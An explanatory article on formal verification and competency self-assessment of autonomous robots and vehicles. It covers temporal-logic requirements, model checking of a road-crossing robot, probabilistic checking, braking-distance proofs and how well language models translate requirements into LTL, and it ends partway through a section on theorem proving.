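# Formal verification and validation of autonomous systems, and how it works with self-assessment

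## What a proof and a self-assessment each claim

Formal verification of an autonomous system uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automated checking to show that a model of the system meets a precisely stated requirement. Validation checks that the requirement is the right one and that the model fits the physical machine and its surroundings. Competency self-assessment is a more recent practice in which the machine estimates whether it can do a given task to a given standard in the conditions it faces. Engineers can use all three to argue that a delivery robot, a driverless car or an unmanned aircraft is fit for use. A proof and a self-assessment can both sound like a promise that the machine will do well, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge the risk.

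### Autonomy and the limits of testing

An autonomous system receives a goal and works out how to reach it. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the consensus of a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The group characterises autonomy by independent decisions, little human intervention and a complex, unpredictable environment, and does not require great intelligence. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone and even cleverly, but the group calls it automated, because the plant controls everything the robot can meet and engineers can therefore predict each of its decisions. A robot delivering a parcel along a public pavement is autonomous, because nobody can list in advance what it will meet.

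This openness also rules out exhaustive testing. Suppose only thirty yes-or-no conditions mattered to the delivery robot, such as whether it is raining or whether there is a dog at the gate. They would combine in about a billion ways, and at ten minutes a trip, one robot would need some 20,000 years to try each combination once. Real conditions such as speed, distance and light vary continuously, so there are even more combinations to test. Wing (2020) points out in *Trustworthy AI* that checking behaviours one by one can never be complete for a large or infinite state space.

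Sampling is impractical when the requirement is strict. Leahy and colleagues consider a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, and note that collecting enough real-world data would mean running an unverified vehicle for a long time. If accidents occur at a constant rate, a tester needs roughly three million accident-free hours to claim that figure with 95% confidence, which is about 340 years of continuous driving for a single vehicle. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, observe that field tests can also endanger people and hardware. They value simulation because it lets engineers examine statistically unlikely situations, but it too covers only part of what the program can do.

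### Verification, validation and proof

According to the usual slogan, verification checks whether engineers are building the system right, and validation checks whether they are building the right system. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, make this more precise by separating requirements, which are functions the system must perform, from needs, which are outcomes that people want. Verification then means finding out whether the system fulfils its requirements, and validation means finding out whether it satisfies the needs behind them. Suppose a robot delivers insulin, the requirement is "bring the parcel to the door within ten minutes", and the need is usable medicine for a patient. If the robot arrives in nine minutes but leaves the insulin in full sun, it passes verification and fails validation.

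Engineers can validate a requirement or a model, as well as a finished machine, by asking whether it is adequate for its purpose. Kannan and Salado treat all such work as building knowledge, and they add that it rarely yields certainty. A correct formal proof does give certainty, but only about the model. Engineers need other grounds for believing that the model resembles the robot.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The output is yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property, which engineers can use to look for the problem.

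*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) compares proof with testing and simulation. A test runs a real robot in a real place. A simulation runs the control software against a model of the hardware and physics, and can be repeated cheaply many times. Both can reveal faults, but they can't show that there are none, because they cover only the scenarios someone tried. A proof also works on a model, but it covers every execution of that model, even when there are infinitely many. For example, a tester might fix the top speed at 2 metres per second, while a proof can leave it as a symbol *V* and cover all speeds from zero to *V*, for any *V*. However, the engineer must write the requirement as a precise formula, and the proof does not establish whether the model is realistic.

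Some researchers use "verification" more loosely. Leahy and colleagues count testing as a form of it, and Seshia and colleagues apply "formal verification" even to simulations that only search for violations of a formal property. Only a proof or an exhaustive check justifies saying that a violation never occurs, and that claim applies only to the model.

### The form of a guarantee

Wing writes the traditional verification task as *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that the model *M* satisfies the property *P*. For systems that interact with their surroundings she adds a term *E*, which makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. With *A* for all the assumptions and *S* for the specification, every model-level guarantee has the form

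*A*, *M* ⊨ *S*

or in words: if the assumptions *A* hold, the model *M* satisfies the specification *S*. Each letter has a plain meaning for the delivery robot.

- The model is the mathematical description on which the proof runs: equations for how the robot's position and speed change when it accelerates, steers or brakes.
- An assumption is a condition that the proof takes for granted: the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second.
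- The specification is the requirement in a precise language, usually a logic: at every moment, the distance between robot and obstacle is greater than zero.

Mitsch and colleagues supply a real case. In their simplest model, with stationary obstacles, the robot may choose a new path and accelerate only if the gap to the nearest obstacle exceeds

*v*²/2*b* + (*a*/*b* + 1)(*aε*²/2 + *εv*)

where *v* is the current speed, *b* the braking power, *a* the maximum acceleration and *ε* the longest time before the controller can act again. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from its present speed. The second allows for the worst the robot could do in the meantime, which is to accelerate for the whole delay and then have to brake off the extra speed.

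The gap a robot needs depends heavily on its braking, *b*, as some illustrative figures show. At 1.5 metres per second, with acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, braking of 2 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the formula requires 1.04 metres. A robot 1.05 metres from a bollard may therefore accelerate. If wet leaves have halved the braking, the same manoeuvre needs 1.77 metres, and the robot hits the bollard at about 1.2 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about braking was false, and in that case it doesn't establish whether the robot will stop in time. With a longer gap, the same robot on the same leaves would have stopped. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assured Autonomy* that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that engineers must state explicitly what it does and does not guarantee.

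This is less of a problem for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such a program runs on a fixed and known machine model, whereas a robot's designer knows only part of the environment in which the robot will operate. The paper suggests that it may be practical to prove the more modest claim that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This avoids having to model the real environment, but it leaves open whether the system's knowledge is true.

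The assumptions of a proof overlap with the operational design domain, a car industry term for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, time of day and type of road. For the delivery robot, the domain might be pavements in one district, in daylight, without snow or ice. Designers set this domain for the whole machine, but each proof has its own assumptions, so a condition can be inside the domain and still violate an assumption, as the wet leaves did with the braking assumption.

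Not every model consists of equations of motion. Many planning programs rest on a Markov decision process, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, define by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action, and earlier history makes no difference to them. For the delivery robot, a state is the street corner where it stands, an action is to turn left, a transition probability is the 90% chance that the next crossing is clear, and a reward is a point lost for every minute on the road. A policy assigns an action to each state. The best policy maximises the expected value of

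*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor *γ*, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Israelsen and colleagues work this out for an autonomous doughnut truck that has to reach its destination while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on arrival. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are arbitrary, but they encode preferences, so a designer who changes them gets a truck that takes more or less risk.

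### Judging competence for one task

The dispatcher of the doughnut truck must decide whether to let this run go ahead, and cannot settle that with a general proof. Israelsen and colleagues set out a scheme for such judgements. The agent is the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions. It works in a context, which includes the environment, the starting state and the hardware, so the same software on a robot with a weak battery is the same agent in a new context. The agent's work produces outcomes, such as an arrival time. An evaluator compares these outcomes with a competency standard, such as a maximum time or a minimum reward. The evaluator may be a user, a designer or a separate program. If the agent itself is the evaluator, the result is a self-assessment.

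The comparison can take place before, during or after the task. The delivery robot could forecast its arrival before it sets out, revise the forecast when it finds a street closed, and afterwards check the result against the forecast. A system's statement can also be broad or narrow. "The drone can carry heavy packages in rough weather" is broad. A narrow statement gives the range, payload and wind speed, so a dispatcher can act on it with far less guesswork.

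A machine could judge its competence by checking whether each of its design assumptions still holds. Israelsen and colleagues cite work that does this, but they think it is hard to carry out. A sophisticated agent can depend on a huge number of assumptions, and checking them could take more computing than making the decisions themselves. A broken assumption may also change the odds without determining the outcome, since the truck can still succeed by luck if the gang's motorcycles break down. Israelsen and colleagues prefer to estimate the distribution of outcomes and compare it with the standard, which gives a matter of degree rather than the yes or no of a proof.

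### Hard and soft assurances

The two sorts of evidence also serve different people. In *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how machines can influence human trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) call the first sort hard assurances. These are structured evidence on whether a system works according to its design specifications, and they include proofs and other results of verification and validation, such as test records. They are used for certification and often mean little to the person operating the machine. Soft assurances are properties or behaviours of the machine meant to affect the user's trust and the actions that follow from it. A forecast of success is a typical example.

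A good soft assurance may well lower trust. The survey warns against both misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). It recommends targeting users' behaviour, because what users say about their trust predicts that behaviour poorly.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online experiment with 155 participants that partly supports this. Participants guided a simulated robot past craters by steering it or letting it drive itself. In some rounds the robot first reported its confidence, calculated from 100 simulated runs, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". With these reports, teams lost the robot significantly less often and gave up more often, perhaps because low reported confidence led people to expect a hard task. Trust ratings rose slightly, but the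 change was not statistically significant. The task took place in a small grid world whose rules were already built into the robot's planner. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can use an informed forecast, but it provides little evidence about how good a robot's forecast would be on a real street.

### Two claims about one robot

Suppose the delivery robot is about to leave the depot. Its makers hold a proof, and its screen shows a forecast.

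| | Proof | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It never hits an obstacle, if it brakes as modelled | It is 82% likely to deliver within ten minutes today |
| Scope | Every execution of the model | One task in one context |
| Standard | No collision while the robot is moving | Arrival within ten minutes |
| Timing | Before deployment | Before departure, with updates on the way |
| Main reader | Certifier or safety engineer | Dispatcher |

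The proof does not imply the forecast. The model of Mitsch and colleagues allows the robot to brake at any time, so a robot that brakes for ever satisfies the safety property without delivering anything. They therefore give separate proofs that a safe robot can still reach its goal. Even those would not yield the 82%, because a robot that can reach its goal may still be unlikely to do so in ten minutes on a busy afternoon. Luckcuck and colleagues note more generally that a system can be so restricted in the name of safety that nobody can use it.

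The forecast doesn't imply what the proof establishes, either. A robot could scrape a parked bicycle on one trip in fifty and still be on time. Adding "without a collision" to the standard doesn't rule out collisions, since 82% success leaves 18% failure, any part of which could be collisions. If the forecast came from 100 simulated runs with no collisions, the true collision rate in the simulator could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

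The claims can also fail separately. On market day the crowd slows the robot and the forecast drops to 40%, but the guarantee still holds. When the brake pads wear thin, the guarantee no longer applies, but the forecast may stay at 82% because worn pads hardly change the arrival time. Different observations also count against each claim. A single collision with every listed assumption intact is enough to show that the model is missing something, whereas one late parcel shows almost nothing about a forecast of 82%. Judging that forecast requires knowing its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which takes many trips to measure. Out of 100 trips with an 82% forecast, anything between about 74 and 90 punctual arrivals would be unremarkable.

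Engineers can also prove probabilistic statements, so the use of percentages is not the whole difference between a proof and a self-assessment. For example, they can prove that in a given Markov decision process the robot arrives on time with a probability of at least 82%. This is a claim about a model, and it holds for today's trip only if the transition probabilities are right for today. A self-assessment that runs its simulations on the same process depends on the same condition, though the screen usually doesn't show it. If both rely on the same wrong figure for the brakes or the crossings, both will be wrong, and the dispatcher will learn nothing from their agreement.

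## Writing the requirement and the operating conditions

The specification *S* in a guarantee usually starts as an English sentence, such as "the robot must be careful around people and deliver promptly". No program can check that sentence, because nobody has defined "careful" or "promptly". So engineers first choose conditions that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is touching something" or "the parcel is at the door". They then use a language called a temporal logic to state how those conditions may follow one another.

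### Three requirements in logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run of a system as an endless sequence of steps. To the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) it adds four main operators:

- G *p*: *p* holds now and at every later step.
- F *p*: *p* holds now or at some later step.
- X *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
- *p* U *q*: *p* holds at every step until *q* does, and *q* does hold at some point.

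"The robot must never hit anything" becomes

G ¬*collision*

which reads "at every step, the robot is not in a collision". This is a safety property. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, explain safety as bad things never happening and liveness as good things eventually happening. "The robot must deliver what it accepts" is a liveness property:

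G(*accepted* → F *delivered*)

or "at every step, if the robot accepts a parcel, then at that step or a later one it makes a delivery". A recording of a single crash refutes the safety property. No recording of finite length can refute the liveness property, because the delivery may still come, and a parcel that arrives ten years late satisfies it. The formula also has a gap that the English hides. If the robot accepts two parcels and delivers one, that delivery satisfies the formula for both, so a robot that carries several parcels needs a formula for each.

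Neither formula can express "the robot should usually arrive within ten minutes". Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can, because its formulas refer to all the ways in which a run may continue from a state, together with their probabilities. With one step per second, the requirement becomes

P≥0.82 [F≤600 *delivered*]

or "the probability that the robot delivers within 600 steps is at least 0.82". In a Markov decision process that probability depends on which actions the robot chooses, so the engineer must also say whether the bound applies to one fixed policy or to every possible policy.

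To formalise a requirement that contains a word like "usually", someone has to choose a number, such as a probability of 0.82. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, using FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. An engineer fills in a sentence template with fields such as condition, component, probability, timing and response, and the tool generates the temporal logic. One completed sentence is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". Some English requirements split into several formal ones and others demanded the same behaviour, which left 117 distinct requirements. The word "timely" became 5 ticks of the clock in one place and 30 seconds in another, and detecting possible collisions with "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.

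Those figures came from an expert's experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory, and it took about ten hours of discussion with that expert to settle unclear wording. The figures make the requirements checkable, but they still need validation. A robot that detects each possible collision with probability 0.9, independently of the others, has only a 12% chance of detecting twenty in a row.

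### From a target for the vehicle to requirements on its parts

The full accident target that Leahy and colleagues discuss is fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers cannot check a camera or a brake directly against that figure. Leahy and colleagues explain that, for conventional machines, engineers use a step called refinement to derive reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system that together achieve the target.

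Suppose a car meets an obstacle in its lane once every 100 hours, or 10,000 times in a million hours. It must then fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. For every 100,000 obstacles, the engineers might allow the sensors to miss 5, the planner to choose wrongly in 1 case and the brakes to fall short in 3. The chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum, 9 in 100,000, so the car would have at most 0.9 accidents of this sort per million hours.

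Every part can meet its requirement and the car can still miss the target. If obstacles turn up every 20 hours, the same failure rates allow 4.5 accidents. The list of requirements may also be incomplete. Engineers who make the sensors more sensitive to miss fewer obstacles may produce a car that brakes for shadows and gets hit from behind, and none of the three requirements covers that. The requirements may also be incompatible. If the sensors must detect obstacles at 80 metres and the brakes must stop the car within 90, both can pass their tests and the car can still hit the obstacle. The refinement is therefore itself a claim that the vehicle will meet its target if the parts meet their requirements and the assumptions hold. Leahy and colleagues call for research on how to verify that such refinements are correct and complete.

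Interactions between parts are especially easy to miss. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with three functions that were each simple to build on their own: a path planner, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a controller that limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed, to protect the steering. On a sharp turn at an intersection, beside a concrete barrier, the car could not steer quickly enough to follow its path, so it drifted towards the barrier and braked. Slowing down tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection.

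Refinement also has to connect different kinds of description. Leahy and colleagues give the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Seeing involves sensor signals, deciding to stop involves program logic, and stopping involves physics. A proof about one does not automatically carry over to the next.

### The operating conditions as assumptions

Everyday descriptions of an operational design domain, such as "daylight, no snow or ice", are too vague for a proof. Engineers have to turn each phrase into a condition that a person or sensor can measure, and then into an assumption in the proof. For the delivery robot, the result might look like this, with invented figures:

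| Everyday wording | Measurable condition | Assumption in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | At least 1,000 lux at the camera | The camera detects a person 5 metres away |
| No snow or ice | Surface above 3°C, no lying snow | Braking of at least 2 metres per second squared |
| Pavements only | Position on a listed pavement | Nothing approaches faster than 3 metres per second |

The step from the middle column to the right-hand column needs evidence, because the wet leaves that halved the robot's braking would pass the test in the second row.

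The way in which the formula combines assumption and requirement matters too. Let *inside* mean that every listed condition holds at the current step. The obvious formula is

G *inside* → G ¬*collision*

or "if the conditions hold throughout, the robot never collides". But suppose that the robot hits a bollard in its first minute and it begins to snow twenty minutes later. The conditions did not hold throughout, so the formula is true and the collision doesn't count. Moving the G outside, to G(*inside* → ¬*collision*), forbids every collision that happens in good conditions. That may be too strict, because it also forbids one in which the robot skids off a patch of ice and hits something on dry ground. A third version is

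¬(*inside* U (*inside* ∧ *collision*))

or "the robot never collides while the conditions have held without a break since the start". It counts the bollard and excuses the skid, but it also excuses everything that happens after the first lapse. Which formula is right depends on what the operator promises to the public.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

A robot with a flat battery satisfies G ¬*collision*. A reviewer can expose this weakness by asking what the laziest possible machine would do, and if standing still meets every requirement, the specification needs a liveness property as well. That property needs its own assumption, since no robot can deliver through a gate that stays locked. The engineer might write

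G F *path_clear* → G(*accepted* → F *delivered*)

where G F means "again and again, without end".

Deadlines can disappear in translation. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave an inspection robot for nuclear sites a small safety program that can overrule its navigation software. The English requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. FRET can express explicit times, but AJPF, the model checker they used (a program that searches every run of a model), has neither a clock nor the X operator. They therefore checked

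G(*too_close* → F *stopped*)

or "whenever the robot is too close, it stops at some point". At half a metre per second a robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, yet this formula accepts one that hits the obstacle and stops an hour later. The warning sign is a time word in the English with no counterpart in the logic. Metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators, could keep the deadline by writing F[0, 0.1] for "within a tenth of a second". Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. In their laboratory the robot did stop every time they moved obstacles into its way, so the evidence on timing comes from those tests and not from the proof.

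Their formula also concerns the safety program's beliefs. The program records the belief "stopped" right after it issues the stop command, so the formula would hold even if the brakes had failed. They proved separately, on a model of the relay code, that a stop request replaces every motion command with zero speed, but neither proof shows that the wheels stop. The researchers also note that stopping is not always safe, since the robot may stop near a hazard.

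Another wrong reason for a formula of the form G(*p* → *q*) to hold is that *p* never occurs in the model. The formula is then true whatever *q* is, and is said to hold vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity. The test is to check G ¬*p* ("*p* never happens") on the same model, and if it holds, the original formula held vacuously.

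The Safe-ROS check raises this question. Benjumea and colleagues print an excerpt from their verification environment that generates the belief "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the rest of the environment doesn't generate it either, the formula held vacuously. Checking G ¬*too_close* would settle this, because that formula should fail if the environment can generate "too close".

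### Rules that conflict or depend on reasons

Some requirements are hard to write because people have not agreed on what they want. Leahy and colleagues point out that we expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but that it is very difficult to write requirements for what a person finds obviously reasonable.

Even written rules can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two from Singapore's driving handbooks, which require drivers to leave one metre when passing a parked vehicle and never to cross a solid double white line. A car that comes up behind a badly parked vehicle on a narrow road can't pass without breaking one of them. The rules are logically consistent, because the car can wait behind the parked vehicle forever. They conflict only when somebody adds the requirement to reach a destination. An engineer could write an exception for crossing the line when the other lane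 is empty, but regulators would have to decide whether the law allows it.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, thought it impossible at the time to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. They add that a certifier may need to know why a system acted. A car might speed because it has stored the wrong speed limit or because it is avoiding a crash. Both cases may produce the same record of speeds, so a specification that mentions only speed and position cannot distinguish them.

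### Language models as translators

Writing formulas is slow and requires scarce expertise, so researchers have tried using large language models to do it. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the formulas were correct. For 87% to 93% of the requirements, at least one of the five attempts was correct, but someone who can read the logic has to pick it out.

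The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a condition badly (29 cases). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement. One requirement allowed a manual override unless either of two named conditions was active. The models tended to write "if neither condition is active, the override is available", which doesn't forbid the override when one of them is active. Only 17% of the attempts at that requirement succeeded.

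Longer requirements are harder to translate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems for *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*. GPT-4o, prompted directly, translated 49 of them correctly (44%). It found 98.5% of the individual conditions but often combined them wrongly, for instance by dropping an "eventually" or by reading "unless" as a plain "not" when it meant "until". When the model instead broke each sentence into a tree of smaller clauses, which fixed rules turned into a formula, accuracy rose to 88%, leaving 13 wrong formulas. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with explicit deadlines, which they regard as beyond LTL, so their results don't show how well either method would translate a requirement like the inspection robot's.

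Other studies found the opposite weakness. *GinSign* (2025) reports that earlier translators trained for the task got the operators right 95% to 100% of the time. When every condition also had to match a name in the target system, the accuracy of one of them, Lang2LTL, fell to 74%, 59% and 39% in three test domains. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o scored 8% without examples and 15% with five, mostly because it used the wrong names or invented new ones. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the tasks. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models choose their own names, which makes translation easier. An engineer must then connect the formula to the robot's actual signals, and an accuracy figure that leaves out this step is of little use.

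The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes are dangerous because a wrong formula can still be grammatical. When Ma and colleagues prompted GPT-4o directly, 89% of its formulas were grammatical, but only about half as many were correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model checker given a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

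### Testing a specification before the proof

Asking people to read the formula and approve it is a weak safeguard. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether specifications would always make a team of robots win a simple game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which is similar to LTL but has time limits and numerical signals. On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants accepted bad specifications too readily and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

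Concrete examples are easier for the reader. The reviewer writes down a few runs and decides which ones the robot should be allowed to produce before evaluating the formula on each. Here are four runs for the inspection robot and the formula G(*too_close* → F *stopped*).

| Example run | Should it be allowed? | Does the formula allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at 4 cm, robot stops in 0.05 seconds | Yes | Yes |
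| Obstacle at 4 cm, robot hits it and stops a minute later | No | Yes |
| Obstacle at 4 cm, robot never stops | No | No |
| No obstacle comes near | Yes | Yes, vacuously |

The second row shows, without a formal proof, that the deadline is missing. FRET helps with this kind of check because it includes a simulator and explains each requirement in words and diagrams (*Monitoring ROS2*, 2022).

The reviewer can test whether the examples are good enough by mutating the formula, for instance by removing a deadline, and checking whether the answer changes for at least one run. Only the second row distinguishes "within a tenth of a second" from "eventually". *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a mutation asserting that the triggering condition never occurs. If every example satisfies that mutation, as the last row does,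 the examples never exercise the requirement. The reviewer can also mutate the program. Deleting the stop command from the Safe-ROS agent while keeping the line that records "stopped" would leave the agent's formula true, which shows that the formula doesn't depend on the command.

A set of requirements also needs a realisability check, which tests whether some system could meet them all, whatever its surroundings do. FRET offers this check, which could uncover a conflict like the one between the two Singapore rules if the specification also requires the car to get past.

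None of these checks can supply a requirement that nobody thought of. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, much of the detail came from discussions with the industrial partner rather than from existing documents. Chakraborty and colleagues had a specialist in robot-assisted dressing check every formula for the intended behaviour and a specialist in FRET check the logic. Example runs also help, because a nurse or a site manager who can't read temporal logic can still say whether the robot in the second row did anything wrong.

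## Proving the requirement on a model

Once engineers have a specification, they need a model and a method for checking the model against the specification. The method depends largely on what the requirement is about. If the requirement concerns a sequence of decisions, a model with finitely many states may be enough, and a program can search them all. A requirement that includes a probability needs a model with probabilities. A requirement about motion needs differential equations, and engineers then either prove a theorem about the equations or compute bounds on where the machine can go. If nobody has written the controller yet, a synthesis tool can try to build one from the specification.

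### Model checking a road crossing

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a road at a pedestrian light. The robot is at the kerb, on the road or on the far side, and the light is red or green, which makes six combined states. The model moves in steps:

- A robot at the kerb drives onto the road if the light is green, and otherwise waits.
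- A robot on the road reaches the far side.
- The light changes or stays as it is.

The robot starts at the kerb in front of a red light, and the requirement is G ¬(*road* ∧ *red*), which means "the robot is never on the road while the light is red".

The checker lists the starting state, then every state one step away, then every state two steps away. After one step the light may be green. After two steps the robot may be on the road, with the light still green or already red. The second case breaks the requirement, so the checker stops and prints the path that led there:

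(kerb, red) → (kerb, green) → (road, red)

In this trace, the robot set off just as the light changed. An engineer has to decide whether the robot's rule or the model is at fault, and here both are. The model left out that real lights stay green for a while, and the robot should set off only when the light has just turned green. The engineer splits green into "new green", which lasts one step, and "old green", which lasts at least one more, and lets the robot start only on new green. The model now has nine combined states, six of which the robot can reach. Searching those six proves the requirement, because the robot is not on the road at red in any of them. The proof relies on a new assumption that the light stays green for at least two steps and the robot can clear the road in one.

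Liveness needs a different search, because no finite trace can refute F *far_side*, "the robot reaches the far side at some point". The checker builds a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads an endless run and accepts it if the run passes through a marked state infinitely often. This automaton accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement, so the checker searches the model for a loop that the automaton would accept. It finds one in which the light stays red and the robot waits forever. If the engineer adds the assumption that the light turns green again and again, the loop no longer counts as a counterexample and the property holds.

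Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example with six regions and a parking signal that is on or off, which gives 12 states. The robot must keep returning to region 5 and must go to region 0 whenever the signal comes on, as long as the signal never stays on forever. A robot that circles through all six regions satisfies the formula. A robot that shuttles between regions 0 and 1 obeys every parking signal but doesn't satisfy the formula, because it never visits region 5.

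Some checkers work on the program itself, which removes one way for the model and the software to differ. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes a project that applied AJPF, the checker from the Safe-ROS study, to the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft. The researchers formalised parts of the UK's Rules of the Air and checked that the program's decisions always obeyed them. Luckcuck notes that such checks assume the sensors are correct.

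### State explosion and abstraction

Adding parts to a model multiplies its states, a problem researchers call state explosion. A robot that can be in any of six regions has six possible positions, but twelve such robots have 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible combinations of positions. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026), a personal account of two decades in the field, describes the main ways of coping with this growth and the limits of each.

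When robots are interchangeable, symmetry reduction lets the checker track only the number of robots in each region, which shrinks the 2.2 billion states to 6,188. Most of that saving disappears once each robot carries a different parcel to a different address. Partial-order reduction avoids checking multiple orderings of steps that lead to the same result, such as two robots moving in separate streets, but according to Donaldson the number of states usually still grows exponentially. Symbolic methods store whole sets of states as formulas and can handle far larger models, though a change as small as the order in which the tool lists the variables may make the formulas unmanageable.

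Abstraction leaves details of the system out of the model. Luckcuck describes a check on software built with ROS, a common framework in which a robot's components send each other messages. The checker verified that no buffer overflows. Only the rate at which each component sends messages and the size of each buffer mattered to that property, so the model included nothing else about the robot.

A sound abstraction allows everything the original model allows and possibly more, so it can raise false alarms. Suppose an engineer again simplifies the traffic light by merging new green and old green. The merged light can turn red at any step and the robot may set off at any green step, so the checker prints the earlier trace with the robot on the road at red. This run is impossible in the full model, because the light would have to be newly green for the robot to set off and about to turn red at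 the same moment. Tools can use the false trace to identify which detail to restore, here the difference between the two greens. Donaldson warns that this refinement loop may continue forever without reaching a proof.

Maps divided into regions are abstractions too. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues assume that a finite model can represent the physical system, and concentrate on the decisions. If the model lets the robot go from region 2 to region 5, someone must still show that its motors and steering can take it there from any point in region 2 while keeping it inside those two regions.

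### Probabilistic model checking

The requirement P≥0.82 [F *delivered*] means "the robot delivers at some point with probability at least 0.82". Checking it requires a Markov chain, which is what a Markov decision process becomes once a policy fixes every choice. The example below uses invented figures, and each step takes two minutes.

| Now at | Delivered next | At the gate next | At the crossing next | Failed next |
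|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gate | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Let *x* be the probability of an eventual delivery from the crossing and *y* the same from the gate. Each equals the sum, over the possible next states, of the chance of going there times the chance of success from there:

*x* = 0.80*y* + 0.15*x*

*y* = 0.70 + 0.20*x*

Putting the second equation into the first gives 0.69*x* = 0.56, so *x* is 0.812 and *y* is 0.862. A robot at the crossing therefore misses the requirement by less than one percentage point. The shortfall comes from all the failing runs together, so no single run is a counterexample.

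With a deadline of ten minutes, the checker works backwards instead. With one step left, a robot at the gate succeeds with probability 0.70 and a robot at the crossing cannot succeed. With two steps left, the robot at the crossing succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56. Three more rounds give 0.775 for five steps, so the deadline lowers the probability of success by nearly four more percentage points.

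If the robot has a choice, the equations contain a maximum or a minimum. Suppose that at the gate it can also call the customer, which leads to delivery with probability 0.78 and otherwise to failure. The best policy never calls and keeps the 81% chance of delivery, while the worst always calls and succeeds 73% of the time from the crossing. A requirement that must hold for every policy has to be checked against the 73%.

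The answer is sensitive to the estimated figures. If the robot fails at the crossing 10% of the time instead of 5%, and reaches the gate correspondingly less often, *x* falls from 81% to 75%. Engineers can also use this sensitivity to choose design changes. Raising the success rate at the gate from 70% to 72% by reducing failures there increases *x* to 83%, which meets the requirement.

PRISM is a widely used tool for such models, and the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues lists its use on swarms of foraging robots. When a model is too large to solve, some tools sample runs from it and produce a statistical estimate, which does not cover every run.

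### Theorem proving and the braking robot

Neither kind of model checking above deals directly with speed and distance, which take infinitely many values. Mitsch and colleagues model their ground robot as a hybrid system, which combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion. In each round of a loop, the controller chooses an action, and the robot then moves according to its differential equations for at most the control period *ε*. The controller may always brake, may stay put if the robot has stopped, and may accelerate along a new curve if the robot passes the clearance test.

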